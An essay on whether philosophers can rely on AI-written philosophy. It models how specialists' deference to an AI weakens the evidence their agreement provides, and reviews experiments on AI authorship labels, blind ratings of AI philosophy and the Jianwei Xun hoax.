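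Lewis Ross's *Are Philosophers Absurd?*, a 2026 draft for the Aristotelian Society, surveys philosophers' scepticism about relying on one another's word. Some philosophers explain it by saying that philosophical questions have no true answers. Others say that philosophers aim at something other than truth or knowledge, a view Ross attributes to Hills in the case of morality. A more moderate explanation is that experts disagree so much that choosing one to believe would be arbitrary. On this view, philosophers could defer once the experts agreed, so it matters a good deal whether that agreement itself came from deference.

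Ross accepts that philosophers shouldn't settle the big questions, such as what makes an action right, by asking a colleague. But he argues that they can reasonably rely on each other within a *research programme*, a group whose members share enough assumptions and methods to build on each other's work. A social choice theorist may trust another's proof from axioms they both accept, and a philosopher who judges policies by their effects on welfare may rely on a like-minded colleague's analysis of a healthcare programme. Philosophers would have little reason to divide their work into thousands of narrow questions if they could never rely on each other's findings.

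Ross's argument could apply to an AI that worked from a research programme's assumptions, but it would support only limited conclusions. Ross describes reliance on colleagues as an efficient way for members of a programme to reach beliefs they would probably have reached anyway. If welfarists accept an AI's answer on that basis, their agreement is at most evidence about what follows from welfarism, and it gives someone who doubts welfarism no further reason to accept the answer. Ross also thinks that most research communities are probably wrong, because so many contradict each other.

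Dellsén thinks experts should keep their autonomy because it makes their field's agreement more useful to others, including laypeople and experts in other fields. This reason isn't specific to philosophy. He gives it even though he grants, at least for the sake of argument, Zagzebski's claim that a person who trusts her own careful judgement must, to be consistent, equally trust others who are just as well placed. In a later paper, he calls this reason for thinking for oneself altruistic and limits it to people whom others might consult on the question.

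If an AI reasoned better than the specialists, they would lose more accuracy by remaining autonomous. A specialist who is right 70% of the time would give up 20 percentage points of accuracy if she ignored an AI that is right 90% of the time. She can avoid this loss by believing the AI's answer but reporting only what her own examination supports, like the doctor who gives a second opinion. Dellsén compares this to the rule that jurors must disregard hearsay, even if it would and should affect what they privately believe.

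She may still be tempted to skip the examination. Elga notes that when a person has 99 equally good peers, thinking for herself can seem pointless, since her view will count for only a hundredth of the total. Christian List and Philip Pettit analysed this as a free-rider problem, in which each person relies on others to do the work. If every specialist reasons this way about the AI's paper, nobody checks it.

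### Counting the AI's credibility once

Suppose an onlooker thinks the AI's record gives its answers a likelihood ratio of 9. If she starts at even odds, she should be 90% confident in an answer once she learns that the AI proposed it. She then hears that a specialist accepts the answer because the AI is usually right. If she multiplies her odds by 9 again, she counts the AI's record twice and becomes almost 99% confident, although she has learned nothing new about the answer. The specialist's acceptance should change her confidence only if the specialist examined the argument or knows something about the AI's record that she doesn't.

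Usually the onlooker won't know which specialists deferred. Suppose a share *d* of them accept whatever the AI proposes. The others check the argument and accept a correct answer with probability *a* and an incorrect one with probability *b*. The likelihood ratio for one acceptance is then:

(d + (1 − d)a) / (d + (1 − d)b)

The numerator is the probability that a randomly chosen specialist accepts the answer if it is correct, and the denominator is the probability that she accepts it if it is incorrect. A specialist who always defers adds the same amount to both, which brings the ratio closer to 1. This applies Goldman's point about followers to a group in which only some people follow.

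The table gives the results for specialists who, when they check, accept 70% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. We get the figures for ten acceptances by raising the ratio to the tenth power, which assumes that the specialists' verdicts are conditionally independent.

| Share who defer | Ratio for one acceptance | Ratio for ten acceptances | Ratio for one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.33 | about 4,800 | 0.43 |
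| 0.5 | 1.31 | about 15 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 1.09 | about 2.4 | 0.43 |

If the onlooker is 10% confident in the answer before hearing from the specialists, ten acceptances should leave her about 99.8% confident if none of them defer, 62% if half do and 21% if four-fifths do. The first of these results assumes that ten acceptances multiply her odds by about 4,800. Even then, that figure is too high for any real panel, because specialists who read the same paper can all miss the same flaw.

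Knowing who checked would help the onlooker. Suppose half of the specialists defer, and the onlooker learns that exactly five of the ten who accepted had examined the argument. Those five acceptances have a combined ratio of about 69, and the other five add nothing. Without that information, the ratio for all ten is only about 15.

### Why refusals keep their force

Specialists who always defer never refuse, so anyone who refuses must have checked. The ratio for a refusal is:

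(1 − d)(1 − a) / ((1 − d)(1 − b)) = (1 − a) / (1 − b)

The share of specialists who defer cancels out of the ratio for a refusal, so the onlooker can work out the force of one refusal without knowing that share. With the numbers in the table, the ratio is 0.43, so one refusal divides the onlooker's odds by 2.33 whether nobody defers or almost everyone does. When four-fifths of specialists defer, a single refusal outweighs nine acceptances.

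Refusals become rarer as deference becomes more common. If four-fifths of specialists defer, each specialist refuses with probability 0.06 if the answer is correct and 0.14 if it is incorrect. A panel of ten would therefore produce no refusals for 54% of correct answers and 22% of incorrect ones. So the absence of dissent is weak evidence that an answer is correct, although each refusal is stronger evidence than an acceptance.

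Deference can reverse the meaning of a vote. The vote of 12 to 8 for the AI's answer on the non-identity problem has a ratio of about 5 in the answer's favour if no one defers and each specialist is right 60% of the time. If half of the specialists always defer, the ratio falls to about 0.19, or roughly 5 to 1 against the answer. About ten of the 20 would have accepted the answer automatically, so most of those who checked it must have voted against it.

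### What the model leaves out

The onlooker will rarely know what share of specialists defer, but the votes are evidence about it. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that none of them defer and that four-fifths do. If all ten specialists then accept the answer, their acceptances have a likelihood ratio of only about 2.6. The ratio is this low because ten acceptances in a row are much more likely when most specialists defer, so she should now think it more likely that most of them did.

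Many specialists will defer only in part. The formula still works for someone who defers completely on some papers and checks others, but a specialist may read every paper and give the AI the benefit of the doubt. Suppose she accepts 95% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Her acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by about 1.4, while her refusal divides them by 6, because she refuses only when she finds a serious flaw. A refusal from someone who usually trusts the AI can therefore be stronger evidence than a refusal from a neutral reader.

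The model also assumes that nobody refuses for reasons unrelated to the argument. Some philosophers may reject anything an AI writes, perhaps because they dislike the technology or have built a career on the opposite view. If a fifth of the panel always refuse and the rest all check, a refusal divides the odds by only about 1.7, while an acceptance still multiplies them by 2.33. If half defer, a fifth always refuse and the rest check, an acceptance multiplies the odds by about 1.2 and a refusal divides them by about 1.4. Experiments that change only the stated author can help show which bias is more common.

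Few people would accept literally anything from an AI, as Elga's example of the eggplants suggests. If specialists who defer would still reject an outrageous answer, their acceptance is some evidence that the answer isn't outrageous. This helps very little when the AI's mistakes are subtle, because the specialists would then accept correct and incorrect answers alike.

In the earlier example, an AI is right 90% of the time, and 11 specialists are each right 70% of the time when they check its answers. Each specialist will hold more true beliefs if she defers. But if all 11 defer, they will accept all of the AI's wrong answers. If they all check and their verdicts are conditionally independent, a majority will reject about 92% of the wrong answers and about 8% of the correct ones. So it can be rational for each specialist to defer, even though their agreement gives an onlooker who knows they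 all deferred no further reason to believe the AI's answer.

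## Experiments that change only the author label

An experimenter can test whether an author's name sways readers by giving them all the same text and randomly varying the named author. Suppose she tells a random half of a group of specialists that an AI system wrote a paper on the non-identity problem and tells the other half that a philosopher wrote it. Because the split is random, the two halves should be alike on average in knowledge, patience and prior opinions. If their ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the label must be responsible. The *label effect* is how much the stated author changes a rating when the text stays the same.

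If 60% of the specialists accept the paper under one label and 50% under the other, at least one in ten would change their verdict if the label changed. The share could be much larger, because some specialists may trust AI more than they trust philosophers while others trust it less, and their opposite responses to the label would partly cancel out in the totals.

Studies that compare AI texts with different texts by people can't measure a label effect, because readers could prefer one for its content, length or style. Nor can studies that ask readers to guess the author and then check whether readers agree more with texts they attribute to people.

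### Blind comparisons of AI and human moral advice

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked US adults to compare explanations of why ten acts are or aren't wrong. The acts included robbing a passer-by at gunpoint and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. For each act, one explanation came from OpenAI's GPT-4 and the other from a student in an introductory philosophy course. The researchers picked the best student answers from a pool of 68 students. They didn't tell participants that a computer had written anything, and only seven of the 286 people in the final sample guessed it.

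Participants rated GPT-4's explanations as more intelligent, rational, fair and trustworthy than the students', and they agreed with them more. The preference was moderate, since the median participant agreed with GPT-4 on only two more of the ten acts than with the students. Deference to AI can't explain it, because nearly everyone thought they were reading people's work. But GPT-4's explanations were longer, averaging 405 characters to the students' 324. When the researchers revealed that a computer had written half of the texts, 70% of participants named length as a difference, and 70% named word choice.

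In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion and colleagues tested a later model, GPT-4o, against a stronger competitor than undergraduates. They compared its advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times column The Ethicist. According to *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), people who didn't know the source rated GPT-4o's advice more highly than Appiah's. These raters were laypeople, who might miss flaws that a specialist would notice. Some of the dilemmas were also published before GPT-4o's training cutoff, so the model may have learned from Appiah's answers.

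People may prefer AI advice because it is better written. Meincke and colleagues tried to limit the effect of writing style in a pilot study by showing GPT-4 an example of Appiah's writing before it answered 20 of his dilemmas, which were published after the model's release. Readers who didn't know the sources then chose the answer they found more useful. Online participants chose GPT-4's 59.6% of the time, MBA students 51.3%, and a panel of 11 ethics academics and clergy 55.5%. Only the online participants' preference was statistically significant. The experts' true figure could be from about a third to three quarters, so the pilot doesn't show whether experts share the public's preference. The researchers also concede that participants judged the advice and its delivery together.

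Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, collected answers to 60 scenarios from people and from two versions of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, then asked 230 new participants whether they agreed with each answer. On dilemmas such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save five others, participants agreed more with the newer version's answers than with the human ones. The researchers then had a model shorten the older version's answers and add a few typos. Participants who read these rewritten answers showed no preference between the AI and human answers on the same dilemmas.

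This supports the style explanation only weakly. The older version's answers had shown no significant advantage even before the rewriting. The instructions also asked for fewer than 120 characters per answer, which probably removed reasons as well as polish. In the original answers, neither length nor typos predicted whether participants agreed. Style may well account for part of the preference for AI advice, but these studies did not separate its effect from that of the quality of the reasons.

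### Whom readers believe wrote a text

Garcia and colleagues, one of whom works at Google DeepMind, also paid participants for correctly guessing whether a person or an AI had written each answer. Participants were right 64% of the time about the older model's set and 71% about the newer one's. They agreed more with answers they attributed to people, whoever had written them. The researchers call this an anti-AI bias and suggest that people favour their own group.

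The belief was the participant's own guess, however, and the researchers didn't assign it at random. People may simply attribute to AI what they already reject. Suppose participants accept 60 answers out of 100, and the author makes no difference to them. But they expect AI to write bad answers, so they attribute to AI 60% of the answers they reject and only 40% of those they accept. They will then attribute 48 answers to AI, of which they accept 24 (50%), and 52 to people, of which they accept 36 (69%). This looks like a strong bias against AI, although the label has no effect.

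Some of the results fit this reading. Participants were more likely to disagree with answers that used words such as "lives" and "save", which suggest weighing harms against benefits. In the rewritten answers, similar words also made participants suspect an AI. Someone who dislikes trading lives against each other, and who thinks machines reason that way, will both reject such an answer and attribute it to AI, even if neither judgement causes the other. The researchers didn't pre-register the study, and their data are old, collected in early 2024.

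*A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (Cun, Ren and colleagues, 2025) has the same difficulty. Participants rated the logic of two unlabelled texts, one by an AI and one by a human, but about nine in ten could tell which was which. The researchers report that participants' opinions of AI's reasoning strongly influenced their ratings. But someone who has just found an AI's text illogical may think less of AI's reasoning as a result.

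Participants in this study who preferred the AI text praised its concrete evidence and its references to relevant studies. The AI had made up those references, and the participants apparently did not check them. They would presumably have praised the references just the same if a label had named a human author.

### What happens when researchers control the label

In their pre-registered main experiment, Meincke and colleagues showed online participants the pairs of answers by Appiah and GPT-4. One group saw the true source above each answer and another saw no sources. Participants chose GPT-4's answer 46.8% of the time when they could see the sources and 53.7% when they couldn't. Revealing the sources therefore changed at least about 7 choices in 100. In principle it could have changed nearly all of them, if almost as many choices switched to GPT-4 as switched away from it.

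Participants also rated each answer on a seven-point scale. The averages implied by the researchers' regression were about 0.24 points higher for Appiah and 0.15 points lower for GPT-4 when the sources were visible, but the drop for GPT-4 was not statistically significant on its own. Respect for a human expert may therefore have mattered more than distrust of AI. An experiment that only compares a human label with an AI label can't separate these effects, so it also needs a group that sees no label.

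A third group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather get advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI just 27.4% of the time. Their answers may have differed from the other groups' partly because they were picking an adviser, while the others judged which answer was more useful. Even so, philosophers who say they would never trust an AI may not mark down an AI-produced paper once they have read it.

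Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, found no clear effect of author labels on political opinions. Each of 1,601 Americans read a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers randomly attributed the message to an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or left it unattributed. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support with the AI label was about one point lower than with the human label and almost the same as with no label. Neither difference was statistically significant.

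Most readers believed the label they saw, including 94.6% of those shown the AI label and 89.3% of those shown the human one. But the experiment was too small to rule out a modest penalty for the AI label, of up to 2.9 points compared with the human label, or about 30% of the messages' effect. When the researchers dropped the readers who doubted their label, the estimated penalty rose to 1.8 points, just short of significance. That figure is harder to trust because the groups were no longer purely random. Readers who disliked a message may have been quicker to doubt that an expert wrote it, and dropping them would make the human label look more persuasive than it was.

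Something similar may be true of moral advice. Aharoni and colleagues mention research in which advice influenced people's moral judgements to a similar degree whether they thought it came from a language model or a moral adviser.

An AI label can lower people's opinion of a text without changing their view of its conclusion. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, gave a random sample of 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income. For half of them, the article ended with a note that ChatGPT had generated it. The note lowered the article's accuracy rating by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy, but had no detectable effect on support for it. Likewise, a philosopher might call a paper less rigorous because an AI wrote it and still accept its answer.

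Most readers had probably finished the article before they saw the note, so it could affect how they rated the article but hardly how carefully they read it. Half of the participants had read a short introduction to generative AI beforehand. For them, the loss in perceived accuracy works out at roughly 0.08 points, compared with about 0.24 for everyone else. Many people in Britain were still unfamiliar with the technology in mid-2024, which may explain much of the penalty.

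Larger changes can appear when readers are asked about the author. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) had 261 readers in Japan read various texts written by GPT-4o and rate each text's supposed author. The researchers then told them that AI had written a certain percentage of each text, chosen at random between 0 and 100, and asked for new ratings. The disclosure generally made authors seem less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable. Ratings fell most for social and personal writing, and readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant.

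Asking the same people twice controls for differences between readers, but it also makes the purpose of the study obvious, and some participants may have lowered their ratings because they thought they were supposed to. We can also learn little about arguments from the results. Someone who learns that an AI wrote a friend's apology has good reason to doubt the friend's sincerity, but an argument about the non-identity problem is no weaker if its author is insincere.

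In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) had 300 Americans each read one of two short stories by the AI model Claude. They credited the story to a human writer called J. Taylor, credited it to Claude, or named no author. On a seven-point index of quality, the story averaged 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label, and chance could easily explain these differences. The label did affect how much work readers thought had gone into the story. Readers typically estimated that it took 148 minutes to write when it was credited to J. Taylor and 6 minutes when it was credited to Claude.

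Of the 300 participants, 43 (about 14%) couldn't correctly recall the author they had been given, although 42 of those 43 passed a question about the plot. The researchers left all 43 out of the main analysis. Readers who never registered the label can't respond to it, so including them would make the effect on everyone else look smaller than it is.

### Why the results point in different directions

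Across these experiments, which measured different outcomes, labels affected judgements of an article's accuracy and an author's character but had no clear effect on support for a policy. Wang and colleagues suggest that support rests on more stable political views, which a single article rarely changes. A specialist's opinion on the non-identity problem may be just as stable. If so, a label might affect her view of a paper's rigour more than her view of its conclusion.

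The effect of an author label also depends on the task. Garcia and colleagues cite research in which people preferred human judgement about medical decisions but AI judgement on numerical tasks, such as forecasting where songs will rank in the charts. An AI label could therefore raise trust for some tasks. Its effect in philosophy is hard to predict, because philosophy deals with moral questions, where people tend to want a human adviser, but also demands long chains of careful reasoning, which readers may expect an AI to handle well.

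Participants in most of these studies had little at stake. They did not have to defend their ratings, and the texts took minutes to read. A specialist who endorses a paper in print risks her reputation if the paper is flawed, so she has a reason to check it. But a philosophy paper is much harder to assess than a 200-word story, and people have more reason to rely on the author's name when they can't easily judge the text.

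Readers interpret an AI label according to what they know about AI. Most of these experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and many participants had little experience with AI. A specialist who has since read about AI systems proving new mathematical results might take an AI label as a reason for confidence in a difficult argument. A label effect measured in 2024 may therefore have changed in size or even direction.

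An average can also hide an effect that depends on readers' attitudes to AI. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, readers with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the story when it carried Claude's name, while readers with a high opinion showed no such gap. Todasco and Cesare say the subgroups moved in opposite directions, but the results don't establish that readers with a high opinion of AI preferred the AI label.

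If the groups did move apart, ratings should be more spread out under the AI label than under the human one. The standard deviation was 1.54 under the AI label and 1.28 under the human one, but with only about 80 readers per label, that difference could be due to chance.

An AI label might both lower and raise the same reader's enjoyment, so that the two effects cancel out. In an exploratory analysis, Todasco and Cesare estimated that the label reduced enjoyment by making the story seem to have taken less work to write. For one of the stories, they also estimated that the label raised enjoyment by about the same amount in some other way. This is speculative, because enjoying a story may have led readers to guess that it took longer to write.

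### Why a zero label effect doesn't mean anyone checked

The average label effect can be zero even when the author's identity influences every member of a panel. Suppose half the panel would accept 90% of papers with an AI label, while the other half distrust AI and would accept only 50%. If the same papers carried a philosopher's name, everyone would accept 70%. The average acceptance rate is therefore 70% under both labels.

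Readers can ignore who wrote a paper without examining its argument. If a panel accepts 70% of well-written papers regardless of who wrote them or whether their arguments are sound, changing the author label has no effect, but the panel's acceptance is no evidence that a paper's answer is correct.

Another panel might check every argument and still be wary of AI. Suppose it accepts 80% of sound papers and 40% of flawed ones when the label names a philosopher, but 70% and 30% when the label names an AI. The AI label lowers the acceptance rate by ten percentage points for both sound and flawed papers. This is unfair to the AI, but the panel's acceptance is better evidence that a paper is sound when the label names an AI, with a likelihood ratio of 70/30, or about 2.3, compared with 80/40, or 2, when it names a philosopher.

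*Discrimination* is the difference between how assessors treat sound and flawed versions of the same argument. An experiment that changes only the label can't measure it, because everyone reads the same version. The experimenter would also have to give some specialists a sound version and others a flawed one under each label. If specialists accepted the flawed version more often when they believed an AI had written it, that would be good evidence that some of them were deferring to the AI.

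## Philosophers judging AI-written philosophy, with the source hidden or known

Most participants in the label experiments had no training in philosophy. For *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 Chinese-speaking philosophy students and scholars. Every year from 2023 to 2025, the group rated answers to philosophical questions without knowing whether a professor or an AI model had written them.

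### Three years of blind ratings

The raters supplied the questions, each proposing at least two that seemed likely to distinguish people from AI. One called for a rigorous argument that we have free will, and another for a defence of the view that beauty is objective, given how much tastes differ between cultures. Eleven philosophy professors each answered one randomly chosen question, and an OpenAI model answered every question. The raters then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, using a scale they had drawn up together.

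| Year | Model | AI average | Professors' average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 | −0.60 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 | −0.07 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 | +0.44 |

In 2025 the model scored higher than the professors on every quality. Its lead was largest on coherence (4.7 to 4.0) and smallest on originality (3.8 to 3.6). Good prose may explain part of the lead, since an answer needed elegant and expressive language to get top marks for coherence. But if we count only argumentative rigour, philosophical depth and originality, the model still leads by 0.37 points. Style could explain that lead too if it made the arguments look more rigorous than they were.

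The raters' opinion of AI as a philosopher improved in 2024 and fell in 2025. In interviews they said AI lacks originality, although their own blind ratings put the model slightly ahead on it. Meng and colleagues suggest that the scale missed things the raters valued, such as the courage to question a premise. The raters may also have been judging different things in the interviews and the blind test. One student had objected to a model's argument for free will and found that it returned to its original points or brought in an irrelevant theory. Raters in a blind test don't challenge the written answers, so a model could write good answers and still defend them badly.

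Deference to AI probably doesn't explain the high scores in 2025, because the raters had become more sceptical of AI by then. If they recognised the model's answers, they probably marked them down. But they might have mistaken a polished answer from the model for a professor's and given it the benefit of the doubt.

Several features of the study make its results weak evidence. Nine of the 16 raters were students when it began, and only four were professors. According to the text, 12 raters remained in 2025, but the table of participants lists 14. There were only 11 human answers a year, so if five professors had each written an answer one point worse than usual, the human average would have fallen by 0.45, about the size of the model's lead in 2025. Participants received 40 yuan a year, or about $6, so the professors had little reason to try hard. The questions were also assigned at random,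 so a professor of aesthetics might have had to answer one on logic.

Meng and colleagues report no significance tests, describe their statistical analysis as ongoing, and don't say how long the answers were. The preprint also includes a chart of how quickly people finished tasks with and without AI, but the methods describe no such experiment. The same 11 professors scored almost half a point higher in 2025 than in 2023, so the raters may have become more generous or the questions easier. The change in the gap between AI and professors is therefore a better measure of the AI's improvement than the rise in its own score.

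Like the grades on the escalating ladder, these scores measured competence rather than acceptance. The six qualities did not include whether the answer was right, and "accuracy" meant only that it stated concepts correctly.

### Telling Dennett from a model of Dennett

An older experiment, reported in *Creating a large language model of a philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023), tested whether philosophers could recognise an author. In March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3 extra training on 15 books and 269 articles by Daniel Dennett, who wrote about consciousness and free will. They put ten questions to Dennett and the model and collected four of the model's answers to each, without picking the best ones. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work then tried to find his answer among the five.

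Random guessing would have been right 20% of the time. The experts were right 51% of the time, though the researchers had expected at least 80%. Readers of a philosophy blog, 45% of whom had a doctorate in the subject, were right 48% of the time. Members of the public were right 24% of the time, which could easily have been luck.

These figures measure how well the model imitated Dennett, not how good its philosophy was. On the question of whether we could build a robot with beliefs, only five experts picked Dennett's own answer, while 11 picked the same one of the model's answers. Dennett had replied that today's machines have no beliefs, which seemed to conflict with some of his early work, and he later wished he had added a sentence to explain. The experts were comparing each answer with what they knew of his views, and the real one was uncharacteristic, so few chose it.

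Another eight experts chose an answer denying that a chess computer has a more wonderful kind of inner representation than a person. Nobody had suggested that it did, and the researchers thought few people would make that mistake. The experts may have noticed the oddity and chosen the answer anyway, but they were trying to pick out the answer that sounded like Dennett, and people doing that may not check the reasoning.

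### When the style gives the author away

The researchers made the punctuation uniform and cut the model's answers to about the length of Dennett's. But they overlooked that Dennett called his friends, the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model mostly used their surnames. On the two questions about Chalmers and Fodor, 80% and 76% of the experts identified Dennett's answer. Their average on the other eight questions works out at 44%.

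A whole paper offers many more clues that an AI wrote it than a paragraph does. It may have a rhythm typical of AI writing or cite articles that don't exist. One of the GPT-3 answers referred to a book Dennett had published in 2003 as coming out next year. Specialists on a narrow subject also know one another's views, so they may suspect an AI because none of their colleagues would have written the paper.

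An organiser can check whether the source stayed hidden by asking raters to guess it, with "don't know" as an option. One simple score is the share of raters who guess correctly minus the share who guess wrongly. Suppose 20 specialists read an AI's paper on the non-identity problem. Twelve guess that an AI wrote it, four guess that a person did, and four don't know. The score is 0.6 − 0.2, or 0.4, which suggests that the blinding failed.

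But the specialists may suspect that AI wrote whatever they are given to read. If they make the same guesses about a paper by a person, that paper scores −0.4, and the average of the two scores is zero. This would mean they can't tell the papers apart, which we couldn't discover if they read only the AI's paper. Most of them would also have rated both papers believing that an AI wrote them. The comparison between the papers would be fair, but an onlooker wouldn't know how the specialists would have rated either paper without that belief.

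Small panels give only a rough answer. If 20 people each guessed by tossing a coin, there is about a 13% chance that at least 13 would be right, so a panel in which 13 guess correctly may just have been lucky.

It also matters when raters are asked to guess whether AI wrote the paper. Asking before they give a verdict makes them think about AI while they read. Asking afterwards lets the verdict influence the guess, because people may attribute to AI whatever they dislike. One solution is to have a separate group do the guessing. They could read a part of the paper that shows its style but not its main argument, such as the survey of earlier work, and explain their guesses. If they can identify the AI from that part alone, the organiser needs to edit the style. Even if they can't, the raters might still recognise the AI from the argument, and editing can't prevent that without changing what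 they are supposed to judge.

Meng and colleagues did not report asking their raters to guess whether AI had written an answer. The raters had designed the questions to expose AI, so they were presumably looking for it, but we don't know how often they identified it correctly.

### One AI idea among three from an encyclopedia

Another way to hide an author's style is to have someone else summarise the ideas. Jacob Pfau planned to do this for a test he announced on Manifold, a site where people bet on future events. *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?* called for three judges who had a philosophy degree or were studying for one. Each judge would read four summaries of less than a page. Three would describe ideas from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that were new to the judge, and the fourth would describe an original AI idea that Pfau had chosen for its chance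 of success. The judge would rank the four by how impressive they would be coming from a peer.

The AI would pass with a judge if that judge didn't rank its idea last, and the market would resolve to Yes if the AI passed with at least two of the three judges. One trader pointed out that Pfau could help the AI by choosing dull entries from the encyclopedia. Pfau then changed the rules so that each judge would choose and summarise the entries for the next judge.

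It was still an easy test. If the AI's ideas were as good as the encyclopedia's, or if the judges ranked the ideas at random, each AI idea would avoid last place 75% of the time, and the AI would pass with at least two judges 84% of the time. If the AI's ideas were clearly worse, and each had only a one in four chance of beating any given encyclopedia idea, each would avoid last place about 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³), and the AI would pass about 62% of the time. Pfau posted a similar calculation to warn traders how much luck was involved, though he thought it overestimated the AI's chances.

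Traders on Pfau's market were more pessimistic, putting the chance of a Yes at 16% in mid-December 2025. How the market resolved is unclear. An AI whose ideas matched the encyclopedia's would be only about 1.4 times as likely to get a Yes as one whose ideas lost three comparisons in four. The judges also had less than a page on each idea, so they could assess how clever it sounded but not whether a full argument for it would work. Summarising a paper hides its style but also removes most of its reasoning.

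### A contest in which every essay is by AI

The entries in the AI Philosophy Competition of 2026 are openly AI-produced. Daily Nous' *Testing AI’s Philosophical Writing with a Contest* reports that Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell of the National University of Singapore set up the competition to gauge what AI can do in philosophy in a way that other philosophers can follow. Entrants may submit up to three essays on any philosophical topic. AI must have generated most of each essay, though people may guide it, and entrants must explain in a methodology report how they produced the essay.

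The organisers named 12 judges in their announcement, including David Chalmers, John Hawthorne and Hilary Greaves, and promised more. Entries are due by 31 October 2026, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027. The winner gets $3,000, and a separate pool of $5,000 rewards creative methods.

All the essays are labelled as AI-written, so a judge's general attitude to AI can't easily explain why one essay beats another, but it could still raise or lower all the scores. A judge might be impressed that an AI had written a passable paper, or might hold it to a stricter standard than a colleague's. Without essays by people in the pool, nobody could separate that effect from the quality of the essays, so the contest can't show how AI compares with philosophers. Adding a few unlabelled human essays would help, provided the judges knew that some entries might be by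 people.

The winning essay will also be a poor guide to what AI usually produces. If one AI essay in 100 were excellent, a contest with 300 typical AI entries would have a 95% chance of receiving at least one. Entrants can also generate many drafts and submit the best. That doesn't matter if we only want to know whether AI can write an excellent essay, but someone deciding whether to trust the next AI paper needs to know how often AI writes one.

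A first prize will not mean that the judges accept the essay's conclusion. To learn whether an essay changed the judges' minds, the organisers would have to ask their opinions before and after they read it. The organisers could also publish the judges' comments on the losing essays. A judge who points out exactly where an argument fails gives better evidence of having checked it than one who only reports a score.

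The methodology reports could help readers divide the credit between the AI and the entrant. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein describes a paper that Claude mostly wrote, which *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published knowing this. But Goldstein supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors, and he compares his role to that of a heavy-handed PhD supervisor. Publication is therefore some evidence that Goldstein and Claude can together produce a paper worth publishing, but much weaker evidence that Claude alone would have found a defensible thesis or noticed its own mistakes.

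### Should a reader change her verdict when she learns the source?

Eva, Hadsell and Huitt, in *Publishing Robots*, imagine a referee who is about to recommend a superb paper when she discovers that an AI generated all of it. They think she should still recommend it, because journals exist to spread excellent philosophy. They compare the AI to a man who writes an excellent paper in his sleep and tells the editors so. The way he wrote it seems to give the editors no reason to reject it.

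Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) makes the opposing argument that readers need evidence about the quality of the evidence in front of them, and that a human expert's decision to write something is a sign that it deserves attention. An identical text from an AI would lack that sign.

Which side is right depends on how thoroughly the reader can check. Suppose that 60% of well-written papers by experts are sound, but only 30% of equally well-written papers by AI. A referee accepts every sound paper and rejects half of the flawed ones. Her acceptance doubles the odds that a paper is sound, whoever wrote it, so a paper she accepts has a 75% chance of being sound if an expert wrote it and a 46% chance if an AI did. If she rejected 95% of flawed papers, the figures would be 97% and 90%, and the source would hardly matter. If AI papers became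 sound more often than human ones, an accepted paper would be more likely to be sound if an AI wrote it.

Eva and colleagues say their referee feels underqualified to judge such a brilliant paper, which suggests she might well have missed a flaw. They define an excellent paper as original, well written, timely, compelling and insightful, which adds to the problem because a paper could seem to be all of these while resting on a false premise. She can still reasonably recommend publication, since journals often publish arguments that turn out to be wrong. But if AI papers of this kind are less reliable, she has reason to be less confident in the paper's conclusion.

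If an onlooker has already lowered his starting odds because an AI wrote the paper, he should give a philosopher's examination of it the same weight as he would for a paper by a person, so that he doesn't count the source twice.

### Jianwei Xun, the philosopher who didn't exist

In the winter of 2024–25, the Italian press Tlon published *Ipnocrazia* (*Hypnocracy*), a book about power in the age of Trump and Musk. It claimed that rulers now control people by flooding them with competing stories until they have no fixed point of reference. The book was credited to Jianwei Xun, supposedly a Hong Kong-born philosopher living in Berlin. Andrea Colamedici, an Italian philosopher and co-founder of Tlon, had invented Xun and produced the book with the help of ChatGPT and Claude.

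The book did well while readers believed Xun was real. El Cronista's *El filósofo que inventó un autor bestseller con IA* reports three reprints in a month and an interview in the French newspaper Le Figaro. In February 2025, the philosopher Felice Cimatti reviewed the book approvingly in *Svegliarsi dall'Ipnocrazia*. He was relieved to find an author who wasn't frightened of AI, and thought the book described the world we already live in. That month, a speaker also brought up the concept at a public discussion in Cannes, and El País covered it in March.

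Sabina Minardi of the Italian magazine L'Espresso revealed on 4 April that Jianwei Xun did not exist. She had tried several times to interview him, according to *Jianwei Xun, the supposed philosopher behind the hypnocracy theory, does not exist* (Limón, 2025). The search for the author apparently exposed him, rather than a flaw that a reader had found in the theory.

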